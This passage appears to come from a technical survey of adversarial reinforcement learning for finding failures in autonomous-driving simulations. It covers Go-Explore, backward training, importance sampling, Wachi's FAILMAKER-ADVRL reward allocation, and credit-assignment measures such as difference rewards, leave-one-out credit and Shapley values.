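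Testers can sometimes find more collisions by leaving them out of the adversary's reward. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two versions of an adversarial car at a T-junction. Both earned points for speed, progress towards their destination and driving off the road, but only one also earned points for collisions. They tested each version against two cars over 50 episodes. The version without the collision reward had a higher rate of collisions with other cars, at 0.55 against 0.19 for the first tested car and 0.40 against 0.10 for the second. It also learned more steadily during its 101 training episodes, which may explain the difference. The study used only one junction and little training, so it doesn't show that indirect rewards are generally better.

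### Returning to earlier points in a run

Testers can also find failures by changing how the adversary explores, without changing its reward. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must complete several tasks before scoring. Koren and Kochenderfer modified it for adaptive stress testing.

1. The algorithm keeps a pool of "cells". In their version, each cell stands for a step number and a rounded action, and it stores the sequence of actions that led there.
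2. It picks a cell at random, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has seldom visited or chosen.
3. It replays the stored actions, which bring the simulator back to the same situation.
4. From there, it takes random actions until the run ends.
5. It adds any new cells to the pool. If it reaches an old cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the stored version.
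6. It updates the value estimates of the cells along the path and starts again from step 2.

A tester who replays actions never needs to read or save the simulator's internal state, but the simulator has to respond in exactly the same way each time. Koren and Kochenderfer's definition of a cell has another drawback: two quite different situations count as the same cell if the adversary reached them with a similar action at the same step, and the pool then keeps only one of them.

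This kind of search suits a failure like case 1, in which B has to draw level with the tested car 55 steps before A brakes. Ordinary exploration would have to repeat B's manoeuvre by chance each time it tried a new continuation. Go-Explore can return to step 40 and try many continuations from there.

In the crosswalk comparison mentioned earlier, Koren and Kochenderfer tested Go-Explore, tree search and deep reinforcement learning on three versions of the problem. Each method had 100 iterations of 500 samples. In the easy version, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane, average behaviour led to a collision, and the adversary received a distance reward. All three methods found collisions quickly, and deep reinforcement learning found the most likely one. In the medium version, the pedestrian started 6 metres away, collisions required unlikely actions, and there was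 no distance reward. Tree search and Go-Explore still found collisions, with tree search finding the more likely ones, but deep reinforcement learning found none.

The hard version kept the same starting positions but halved the length of each time step, so the same five seconds contained 100 decisions instead of 50. Only Go-Explore still found collisions. The physical situation was the same, so the increase in decisions alone was enough to make tree search fail. These results come from one crosswalk with one pedestrian, and Koren and Kochenderfer did not test several adversaries that have to coordinate.

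### Training backwards from one failure

Go-Explore's second phase begins when the first has found a failure. It uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018 to learn a game from a single demonstration. Training starts near the end of the recorded run, only a few actions from success. When the learner does at least as well as the recording from there, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the learner can complete the whole run.

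In case 1, training could start at step 90 with B already alongside the tested car. A would then only have to learn to brake, and failures would be frequent enough for it to learn from. Once A brakes reliably, the starting point can move back to before step 40, so that B has to learn to draw level. Each stage leaves only a few new choices that could explain a change in the outcome, so this approach helps with credit assignment as well as exploration.

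Koren and Kochenderfer ran this phase for 100 iterations of 5,000 samples on every method that had found a failure, and each time it found a more likely failure. On the easy crosswalk, it brought both tree search and deep reinforcement learning very close to the best possible score of 0.

The recorded failure can also come from a simpler simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched for crosswalk collisions in a simplified simulator, then used one collision as the demonstration in a detailed simulator. Training began 10 steps from the end of the demonstration and moved back 4 steps whenever a batch of runs contained a failure. To avoid getting stuck, the algorithm also moved back when it reached a limit on training at one point. If it moved back five times in a row without finding a failure,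 it rejected the demonstration as a product of the simplified simulator's inaccuracy.

The table gives the number of simulation steps before the first failure in the detailed simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Steps in cheap simulator | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
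| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Much simpler perception system | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm needed between 5 and 44 per cent as many steps in the detailed simulator as ordinary search did. In the first three comparisons, though, it took more steps across both simulators than searching the detailed one directly, so it saves time only if steps in the simpler simulator run much faster. On DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA, it found a failure in 4,060 steps and 10 hours, after 265,450 steps in the simpler simulator. The system tested there was a simple rule-based driver.

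Starting from the policy trained in the less detailed simulator was faster still in the three comparisons where the researchers could try it, and in two of them it took fewer than 3,000 steps in the detailed simulator. But in other trials this version found no failures, even though the algorithm succeeded when it started from an untrained policy. The researchers suspect that the trained policy had become too fixed to explore.

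### Learning what people consider dangerous

Adaptive stress testing depends on knowing how likely each action is, which is difficult when many cars react to one another. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replaced the likelihood term with human judgement. People looked at states from recorded runs and labelled each one as dangerous or not. A neural network learned to predict these labels, and its predictions became the reward at each step:

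$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average predicted danger over several passes through the network, $\sigma^2$ is how much the predictions vary, $\beta$ is a weight, and $h(s)$ is a heuristic based on the distance between the tested car and the car ahead. The reward relies more on this distance when the predictions are uncertain. The human judgements affect only the reward, and the search still begins from the simulator's ordinary starting state.

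In the experiment, a tree search controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested car on a three-lane highway. Each car could choose from five manoeuvres, giving 390,625 possible combinations per step. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared the failures with those from a search that used only the distance heuristic. For each failing run, they measured the share of states that violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal rules for safe driving. From one of the two starting situations, the median share rose from 21 to 32 per cent.

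They also tried a reward based on the tested system's own value estimates, which was high when the system's best action was much better than its average one. This raised the share of unsafe states only slightly. A car boxed in at a safe distance has one good action and several bad ones, so it scores highly without being in danger. When a crash is already unavoidable, all actions are equally bad, so the score is low.

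The experiment measured how dangerous the failing runs were, so it can't show whether human labels lead to a first failure sooner. The reward also applies at every step of a failing run, so it changes the ranking of failures to favour those with a long dangerous build-up. Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted this, but a tester looking for the most likely failure would not.

### Making failures common without losing their true rate

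All of these methods make failures more common in testing than on the road. This is fine when the failures are only used as examples for training an adversary, but the share of test runs that fail is not an estimate of the tested system's failure rate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues aimed for both in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained background cars on data from real traffic to test automated vehicles faster "without loss of unbiasedness", meaning that the estimated failure rate is still correct on average. Their training method applies Liu and Feng's argument that ordinary driving mostly adds noise. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method removes the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The team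 reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient.

Removing uneventful steps from the training data affects how quickly the background cars learn. The estimate of the failure rate needs a separate correction, because the trained cars then create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives each failing run a weight according to how much more likely the testers made it. If real drivers choose actions with probability $P$ and the adversary chooses them with probability $Q$, the estimate from $N$ runs is

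$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \prod_{t} \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t)}{Q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a real driver in A's position brakes hard once in 1,000 runs, and the tested car then crashes half the time. The true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the testers make A brake hard in half of all runs, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 0.25 × 0.002 gives the correct rate of 0.0005. With 10,000 runs, the relative error is about 1.7 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for ordinary driving.

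The correction works well here because the testers changed A's behaviour at only one moment. At every other step $P$ and $Q$ are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the weight doesn't change. When the adversary behaves unusually throughout a run, the ratios multiply and the weights vary widely between runs. If each altered step raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, 100 such steps raise it about 13,800 times. A few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Keeping the adversary's behaviour natural during the uneventful parts of a run therefore helps to keep the estimate stable.

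Testers can also choose the starting scenes without changing how the traffic behaves. To do so they need a failure predictor, a model that estimates the chance $f(x)$ that the tested system will fail from scene $x$. A mature system produces few failures to train the predictor on, but an earlier or weaker version fails more often and can supply the examples. The testers then run the current version mainly on scenes where the estimated chance of failure is high.

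If the predictor were exact, testers would get the estimate with the least variance by drawing each scene with probability proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is how often the scene occurs naturally. Because of the square root, if one of two equally common scenes is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it should be drawn only ten times as often.

However, the weaker version may fail for different reasons. If the predictor gives a scene no chance of failure and the testers never draw it, no weight can correct for the failures they miss, and the estimated rate will be too low. Drawing some scenes at their natural frequency avoids this, but more runs will be uneventful. Starting from a failure found in a less detailed simulator carries a similar risk, since the detailed simulator may contain failures that have no counterpart in the simpler one. Koren and colleagues (2021) accept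 that risk because they aim to find a likely and instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could be a critical flaw when estimating the total failure rate.

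## How did one method turn a single failure into rewards for each adversary and step?

FAILMAKER-ADVRL, which Wachi developed at IBM Research, divides the reward for a failure among the adversaries and their steps. It reruns each failing episode with fewer adversaries to find out which of them contributed, then spreads the reward over the steps according to how close each contributor was to the tested system. Two other parts of the method keep the adversaries' behaviour plausible and make better use of the failures.

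### A reason not to ram

Adversaries trained only to make the tested car fail will drive into it. Wachi considers such failures useless because they don't help developers improve the car's rules. In a talk on the method, he compared what he wanted to an astronaut training exercise in which one astronaut pretends to be ill to test another.

Each of his adversaries therefore has a goal of its own as well. The reward for adversary $i$ at step $t$ is

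$$r_i^t = \hat{r}_i^t + \alpha\,\bar{r}_i^t$$

where $\hat{r}_i^t$ is a personal reward, for example for driving quickly and safely to a destination, $\bar{r}_i^t$ is the adversarial reward, and $\alpha$ sets the weight between them. The personal reward puts a price on ramming the tested car but doesn't rule it out. If a crash costs the adversary 5 points of personal reward and earns it an adversarial reward of 1, ramming is still worthwhile whenever $\alpha$ is above 5. The paper does not give the value of $\alpha$ in the experiments.

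### Finding the contributors

When the tested system fails, the method looks for the adversaries that contributed, in a procedure Wachi calls contributor identification.

1. It reruns the episode with one adversary at a time. An adversary that makes the system fail on its own is a class 1 contributor.
2. It sets the class 1 contributors aside and reruns the episode with each pair of the remaining adversaries, using the same random seed. If a pair makes the system fail, both are class 2 contributors.
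3. It continues with groups of three, four and so on, up to a size $K$ that the tester chooses.

In case 1 of the running example, B blocks a lane and A brakes, and neither can cause the crash alone. The three single-adversary reruns all end safely, and of the three pairs, only A and B produce a collision, so both are class 2 contributors. In case 2, three reruns show that A and B are each class 1 contributors, which leaves no pairs to try. C receives no adversarial reward in either case. The classes are coarser than leave-one-out credit or Shapley values, which give each adversary a number, but they distinguish the two cases, which look identical under a shared reward.

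The number of groups of size $k$ grows quickly with the number of adversaries, so $K$ has to be small when there are many adversaries. Wachi argues that this limit rarely matters because traffic accidents involve only a few cars. However, the method finds no contributors to a failure that needs more than $K$ adversaries, so it rewards none of them. He set $K$ to 2 in his experiment with three adversaries, so they had no incentive to learn a trap that needed all three.

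The procedure can also reward adversaries that did nothing to cause the failure, since it never reruns the episode without any adversaries. If the tested car would have hit a wall even on an empty road, it also hits the wall when only C is present, and the procedure counts C as a class 1 contributor.

The paper doesn't specify whether the adversaries in a rerun repeat their recorded actions or choose new ones. If they choose new ones, A may drive differently once B is gone. The rerun then shows what A's policy can do without B, which is not quite the same as what A's actions did in the original run.

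### Spreading the reward over the steps

The second procedure, adversarial reward allocation, decides how much each contributor receives at each step. It depends on a contribution function $g$, for which Wachi used

$$g_i^t = \exp(-\beta\, d_i^t)$$

where $d_i^t$ is the distance between adversary $i$ and the tested system at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. He reasoned that an adversary should take the action that induces the failure when it is close to the tested system.

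The method first picks a main contributor. It looks at the lowest class that has any members and takes the adversary with the highest value of $g$ at any step, which is the one that came closest. The main contributor, $i^*$, receives a total of 1, divided in proportion to $g$:

$$\bar{r}_{i^*}^t = \frac{g_{i^*}^t}{\sum_{t'} g_{i^*}^{t'}}$$

Wachi writes the reward of every other contributor as a multiple of the main contributor's reward at the same step. One term cancels, which leaves

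$$\bar{r}_i^t = w(k)\,\frac{g_i^t}{\sum_{t'} g_{i^*}^{t'}}$$

The weight $w(k)$ depends on the contributor's class $k$. The experiments used $w(k) = 0.9^{k-1}$, which gives class 1 contributors a weight of 1 and class 2 contributors a weight of 0.9. Wachi found that the adversaries obstruct one another if the weight is too small.

The table shows a worked example of a three-step episode with $\beta = 2$. As in case 1, A and B are both class 2 contributors, and A is the main contributor because it came closest.

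| Step | A's distance | A's contribution $g$ | A's reward | B's distance | B's contribution $g$ | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.322 | 1.00 | | 0.522 | 0.36 |

Together they receive about 1.36, although the terminal signal was only 1, because the method gives the main contributor the full signal and adds rewards for the others. It therefore doesn't strictly divide the signal.

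Unlike the distance rewards of the previous section, this method gives no adversarial reward to an adversary that tailgates the tested car without causing a failure. The main contributor also can't increase its total by staying close for longer, because the same reward of 1 is spread over more steps.

The other contributors have no such limit. Suppose A is near the tested car only in the three steps above, while B stays alongside at a distance of 0.5 for 60 steps. B receives 0.25 at each of those steps, or about 15 in total, compared with A's 1. B still has to contribute to a failure to be rewarded, but the reward strongly favors failures with a long approach.

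### Sampling the failures more often

The last part of the method is the partitioned replay buffer. One half stores episodes in which the tested system succeeded, with personal rewards only. The other half stores episodes in which it failed, with the adversarial rewards added. Each training batch takes a set share from each half. In the simpler of the two experiments, failures made up half of each batch during the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that. Wachi chose these proportions by trial and error.

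Sampling in this way makes failures look more likely than they are. Suppose the tested system fails in 10 per cent of all runs, and in 20 per cent of runs where an adversary takes a certain action. If three quarters of the training data come from failing runs, the system appears to fail in about 87 per cent of runs with that action. Actions are still ranked correctly by how dangerous they are, but the adversary may overestimate what it gains by giving up personal reward, and the algorithm doesn't correct for this.

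Wachi trained the adversaries with MADDPG, a 2017 actor-critic method in which each adversary has its own policy and its own centralised critic.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment used a simple two-dimensional world. The tested agent took the shortest path to its goal but moved away from any adversary that came near. It failed if it hit another agent or a wall. The adversaries had their own goals and lost personal reward if they arrived late or hit something.

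The second experiment used AirSim, Microsoft's driving simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. All the cars followed the same path, which Wachi had recorded from human driving. The tested car steered back towards the path whenever it strayed, and kept its distance from the closest adversary once that car came within a set range.

Wachi compared the full method with versions that lacked some of its parts. The table gives the failure rates Wachi reported for the tested system, as percentages of 1,000 test episodes.

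| Version | Simple world, 1 adversary | Simple world, 3 adversaries | Driving, 1 adversary | Driving, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Both rewards | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Both, with partitioned buffer | 11.4 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, with allocation | 60.8 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
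| Both, with allocation and identification | 79.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Full method | 95.6 | 99.2 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

Allocation made by far the largest difference. With three adversaries in the simple world, it raised the failure rate from 12.9 to 74.3 per cent. How MADDPG learns probably explains much of this. Its critic updates each estimate using the reward at that step and the estimate for the next step, so a reward at the end of an episode spreads back to earlier estimates one step at a time. Allocation assigns some of the reward directly to earlier steps.

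In the driving test with two adversaries, the partitioned buffer added only 1.6 percentage points to the version with neither allocation nor identification, but 15.3 points to the version with both. Replaying failures more often seems to help mainly when their rewards are already assigned to particular steps.

The personal reward also reduced the adversaries' own failures, as Wachi intended. Adversaries without one failed in at least 98 per cent of episodes because they deliberately crashed into the tested system. Under the full method, each adversary failed in 1.0 to 1.4 per cent of episodes in the simple world and 2.8 to 3.4 per cent in the driving test. Adversaries with only a personal reward failed about as rarely.

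These low rates also suggest that the tested agent usually failed by hitting a wall. With three adversaries in the simple world, it failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, but the adversaries' failure rates add up to only 3.7 per cent. If a collision with the tested agent counted as a failure for the adversary too, which seems likely, then at least 95 per cent of episodes ended with the tested agent hitting a wall. Similarly, in Wachi's AirSim example, an adversary passes in the left lane without touching anything, and the tested car hits a rock.

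It is less clear which failures the driving figures include. According to the paper, the adversaries in AirSim aimed to make the tested car have an accident or arrive very late, but in his talk Wachi defined failure as a collision with another car or an object. If late arrivals count, some of the 84.5 per cent may be cases where the adversaries only delayed the car.

### Did identifying the contributors help?

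The table gives only limited support for contributor identification. Adding it raised the failure rate in all four settings, but two of those settings had only one adversary, so there was nobody to choose between. In those two, rerunning the episode with "one adversary at a time" means rerunning it exactly as it was.

| Setting | Without identification | With identification | Gain in percentage points |
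|---|---|---|---|
| Simple world, 1 adversary | 60.8 | 79.6 | 18.8 |
| Simple world, 3 adversaries | 74.3 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| Driving, 1 adversary | 42.3 | 65.6 | 23.3 |
| Driving, 2 adversaries | 56.7 | 69.2 | 12.5 |

The gains were larger with one adversary than with several, so a better division of credit among adversaries can't have caused them.

One possibility is luck, because reinforcement learning can give quite different results when the same training starts from a different random seed. The table has no error bars and no count of training runs. Testing each trained adversary over 1,000 episodes limits the sampling error to about 3 points either way, but that figure doesn't include the variation between training runs.

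The reruns might also filter out failures that happened by chance. The paper mentions fixing the random seed for the reruns with pairs but not for those with a single adversary. If the single-adversary reruns used fresh randomness, a chance failure would often not recur, and the adversary would receive no reward for it. Its remaining rewards would then favour actions that cause failures reliably. That would be useful, but a test that needs less computation could do the same without comparing groups of adversaries.

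The comparison also lacks a version with allocation and the partitioned buffer but no identification, so we can't tell how much identification adds to the rest of the method. Wachi notes that the two versions with allocation but no partition converged more slowly. If they were still improving when training stopped, the table overstates their disadvantage.

### Did the adversaries work together?

Dividing a reward among adversaries is meant to teach them to cause failures that one adversary couldn't cause alone, but the results show little sign of this. In the driving test, one adversary made the car fail in 78.1 per cent of episodes, and two did so in 84.5 per cent. If two such adversaries had acted independently, at least one would have succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes. This estimate is rough, because two cars on the same road can get in each other's way, but the comparison gives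 no reason to think that the adversaries cooperated.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) made a similar criticism in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*. They said Wachi had tested only simple rule-based systems in a simple environment and had not shown any collaboration between adversaries. They partly blamed the personal reward, which they said restricted the adversaries too much for them to explore every kind of interaction and ruled out many accidents for which the tested car would have been responsible.

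The paper's own method does not identify which adversaries contributed to a collision. The adversaries share one policy network, and each earns 10 points when the tested car collides, with a penalty for harsh acceleration or lane changes and a small distance reward. The table shows their success rates against a planner based on value iteration, a standard way of computing good actions from a model of the environment. The last column gives the rate that two independent adversaries would have if each were as successful as the single one.

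| Scenario | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 2 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 47.9% | 76.1% | 73% |
| Merging lanes | 20.2% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Roundabout | 12.6% | 19.8% | 24% |

The merging scenario is the only one with a rate clearly above the independent rate. The second adversary may just have been better placed there, because one adversary always started on the merging lane and any others on the main road. If the adversaries did cooperate, they learned to do so without any division of credit, which fits the earlier StarCraft results for agents that share one network.

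### When closeness is the wrong guide

The contribution function measures how near an adversary was, rather than its effect on the tested system. This was a good approximation in Wachi's two experiments because the tested systems responded to an adversary only when it came close. Rewarding closeness therefore encouraged adversaries to move in and let the tested system swerve into a wall or a rock, which was an effective strategy.

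Case 1 is harder for this method. B's decisive action is to draw level at step 40, but B receives the same reward for every later step at the same distance. If B had blocked the lane from three units away, it would have received only about 0.002 per step. The critic can pass some credit back to the earlier action, but with Wachi's discount factor of 0.95, a reward that arrives 55 steps later counts for only about 6 per cent of its original value.

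A suitable value of $\beta$ depends on the unit of distance. Wachi gives $\beta = 2$ for the simple world, where the tested agent's goal was 0.7 units from the centre, but gives no separate value for the driving test. If a tester used $\beta = 2$ with distances in metres, a car 5 metres further away would count for about 1/22,000 as much, and almost the whole reward would go to the moment of closest approach.

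Wachi suggests that common safety measures could replace distance. One is time-to-collision, the time two cars would take to collide at their present speeds. This would distinguish a car closing in fast from one driving steadily alongside. But it would still miss B's contribution, since B isn't on course to hit anything while it blocks the lane.

### The same failure again and again

Wachi (2021) acknowledges several of these limits in his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Systems*. The tested systems were "not very intelligent" and failed easily, and people could have produced similar failures by moving the adversaries close. The tested system failed in 2.4 to 5.2 per cent of episodes even when the adversaries weren't trying to cause a failure. So the experiments don't show how well the method works when failures are as rare as 1 in 1,000.

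The thesis calls the lack of variety in failures a "critical issue", because a hundred similar failures are worth little more than one. To address this, Wachi trained adversaries in successive generations. After each generation, the method records where the tested agent most often collided. If a later generation causes a collision within 0.1 units of a recorded place, it receives a reward of −1. The method also discards 90 per cent of the episodes in which the tested agent succeeded, so that failures make up more of the buffer.

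He tested this with one adversary in the simple world. An ordinary adversary learned to wait at the tested agent's destination, so the collisions clustered there, with standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.01 units in the two directions. Over five generations, the new method raised the standard deviations to about 0.13 and 0.22. It also trained for five times as many episodes in total, with 35,000 in each generation, but more training would probably not have led the ordinary adversary to other places, because it had already settled on waiting at the destination.

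The pseudocode for this version omits contributor identification and reward allocation, and the experiment compared it with a plain adversary rather than with FAILMAKER-ADVRL. The experiment therefore shows that penalising repeated failures can produce a wider spread of failures, but not whether this works together with the division of credit. With several adversaries, the method would also have to decide which of them should receive the penalty for a familiar collision, just as it must for a reward.

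### How later researchers approached the problem

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) don't cite Wachi, but their later paper, *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mentions similar components: a personal reward, a way of identifying contributors and a balanced replay buffer. Their adversary earns 1 if only the tested car collides, 0.5 if both do, and −1 if only the adversary does. They didn't test the division of credit, and they leave reward allocation among several adversaries to future work.

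Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to designing the reward by hand. In *AED*, they list Wachi's method among those that need a great deal of expert knowledge to balance realism against responsibility for the accident. They asked a large language model to write six candidate reward functions for each type of accident, trained adversaries on each, and had a person choose the best after watching videos of the results. Their method therefore still uses expert judgement, but at a later stage. They didn't compare these rewards with Wachi's, because their handcrafted baseline was a different method. They repeated each training run with three random seeds, and had Wachi done the same, it would have helped to explain his single-adversary results.

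Ayvaz and colleagues also aimed to give each adversary its own credit, but used reward shaping. In their simulations, this worked better than giving each adversary only a local reward or giving all of them a global one.

*KG-ASG* (2026) settles the roles before the run begins. It chooses one primary adversary and a set of supporting vehicles, then generates their paths so that no supporting vehicle may touch the tested car. Any collision must therefore involve the primary adversary, so no reruns are needed to identify it. In case 1, A would be the primary adversary and B a supporting vehicle. But this identifies only the car that made contact, so a tester would still have to run the scenario without B to find out whether B's position mattered.

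*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also uses a counterfactual rerun, but to help decide whether the tested car was responsible for the collision. It keeps the adversary's path fixed and replaces the tested car's response with a reference response. Wachi's reruns instead keep the tested system and remove adversaries to find out which ones were necessary for the failure.

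## How can each adversary's share be measured?

Wachi used reruns to sort adversaries into classes, then set the size of each reward by distance. The rerun outcomes can also serve directly as the reward. If the tested car crashes with adversary B on the road but doesn't crash without B, the difference between the two outcomes measures what B added. Several methods build on this comparison, but they differ in what replaces B in the second run and in whether the tester simulates that run or only estimates its result.

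### The difference that one adversary makes

The idea comes from work on *difference rewards* by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA. Their paper *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) studied data networks in which each router decides where to send its packets. When every router chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets, it ignored the delays it caused for others. Costs per packet were up to 32 per cent higher than when the routers had goals designed to serve the whole network. Similarly, an adversary that earns a reward only when the tested car hits it gains nothing from helping the others.

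A difference reward for agent $i$ has the general form

$$U_i(z) = G(z) - D(z_{-i})$$

Agent $i$ can be given the reward $G(z) - D(z_{-i})$, where $z$ is everything the agents do, $z_{-i}$ is the same without agent $i$, $G$ is the team's reward, and $D$ is any quantity that agent $i$ cannot influence. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states that every reward of this form is aligned with the team's. As long as the other agents act as they did, anything that raises agent $i$'s reward raises $G$ by the same amount. The shared reward is the case where $D$ is 0. A better choice of $D$ subtracts the part of the outcome that is due to the others, which makes the agent's own effect easier to see.

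*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an early test in which simulated agents each chose a night of the week to visit a bar, and the team's reward depended on the attendance. Agents given the shared reward and agents given a difference reward both reached the best possible result, but in one version the shared reward took 1,250 simulated weeks, about five times as long as the difference reward. A third scheme did very poorly and got worse over time. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the individual rewards in that scheme add up to the team's reward. A scheme can therefore divide a reward exactly without teaching agents to earn more of it.

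A common choice for $D$ is the team's reward when a fixed default action $c_i$ replaces the agent's own action:

$$D_i = r(s, u) - r(s, (u_{-i}, c_i))$$

where $u$ is the joint action in state $s$. With a terminal signal, comparing the immediate rewards is useless. At step 40 the reward is 0 whether or not B draws level with the tested car, so the tester has to replace B's action and simulate the rest of the run. Doing this for all 300 choices in the running example takes about 15,000 simulated steps, or 150 times the length of the original run.

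The result also depends on the default action. Suppose B keeps driving beside the tested car at step 70. If the default is to carry on, the second run is identical to the first and B gets 0. If the default is to slow down, B may drop back and free the lane, in which case it gets 1.

*Leave-one-out credit* avoids choosing a default action by removing the adversary for the entire run:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

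$N$ is the full set of adversaries, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the tested car fails when only the adversaries in $S$ are present, and 0 otherwise. This measure needs only one rerun per adversary, but it gives each adversary a single number for the whole run, so it doesn't show which of that adversary's actions mattered.

In case 1, where B blocks the lane and A brakes, removing A prevents the collision, so A's credit is 1 − 0 = 1. Removing B also prevents it, so B gets 1 too. The car still crashes without C, so C gets 1 − 1 = 0. The credits add up to 2 because A and B each get full credit for the same crash.

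In case 2, A brakes and B cuts in at the same moment, and either action alone is enough to make the tested car crash. Removing any one adversary therefore doesn't prevent the crash, so leave-one-out credit is 0 for A, B and C, even though at least one of A and B was needed.

These zeros are misleading about what caused the crash, but they do less harm in training. While B reliably cuts in, A's choice makes no difference to the outcome. If B later stops cutting in, A's credit rises to 1, and A has a reason to keep braking.

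An adversary can also get negative credit in an episode that ends safely. In the earlier example of a spoiled trap, C drove closer, which made the tested car slow down early and avoid the crash. Removing C brings the crash back, so C gets 0 − 1 = −1. Finding such cases requires rerunning the safe episodes too. With three adversaries and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes about 3,000 reruns per failure, compared with three if only the failures are rerun.

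### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the stochastic game, also proposed a way to divide what a group earns. Suppose the adversaries join the road one at a time, and each gets the change in the outcome when it joins. The *Shapley value* is the average of these changes over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

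Here $n$ is the number of adversaries, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the adversaries in $S$ come before $i$. Three adversaries can join in six orders. For each order, the table lists the adversary whose arrival turns a safe run into a crash.

| Order of joining | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | B | A |
| B, A, C | A | B |
| B, C, A | A | B |
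| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | B |

In both cases, A changes the outcome in three orders, B in three, and C in none. A and B therefore get one half each, and C gets 0.

| Measure | Case 1: A, B, C | Case 2: A, B, C | Reruns, 3 adversaries | Reruns, 8 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 7 | 255 |

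The Shapley values always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the outcome with all the adversaries and the outcome with none. This difference is 1 here. If the tested car would have crashed on an empty road, the values add up to 0. Wachi's contributor identification lacks this check because it never simulates the empty road. However, Shapley values can't show whether the crash needed both adversaries or either one alone would have caused it, since they are the same in both cases.

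The number of reruns doubles with each extra adversary, so testers with many adversaries have to sample random orders in which to add them. With 100 orders, the standard error of a share of one half is about 0.05. If adding an adversary never prevents a crash, each order has exactly one adversary whose addition first produces the crash, and the tester can find it by repeatedly halving the list. With eight adversaries, this takes three runs per order. The assumption can fail, as it does in the spoiled trap.

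Shapley values can also conflict with the team's goal when used as training rewards, because they aren't difference rewards. Suppose adversary A can either attack alone, which causes a failure in 80 per cent of runs with or without B, or join B in a trap that always causes a failure but needs them both. B can do nothing alone. A's Shapley value is 0.8 for attacking alone and only 0.5 for the trap, so A learns to attack alone, and the failure rate is 80 per cent instead of 100. Leave-one-out credit gives A 0.8 for attacking alone and 1 for the trap, so it favours the trap. The conflict is a serious drawback of Shapley values for testers who want adversaries to find failures that need cooperation.

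### Estimating the second outcome with a critic

Many simulators can't restart a run from an arbitrary point, and reruns are expensive even where they can. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the reruns with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a centralised critic $Q(s,u)$ that predicts the return when the agents take the joint action $u$ in state $s$. The advantage of agent $i$'s action is then

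$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s,(u_{-i},u'_i)\big)$$

where $\tau_i$ is what the agent has observed and done so far. The sum is a *counterfactual baseline*. It keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's predictions over everything agent $i$ might have done, in proportion to how likely its policy was to do it. The tester doesn't have to choose a default action, because the agent's own policy takes its place.

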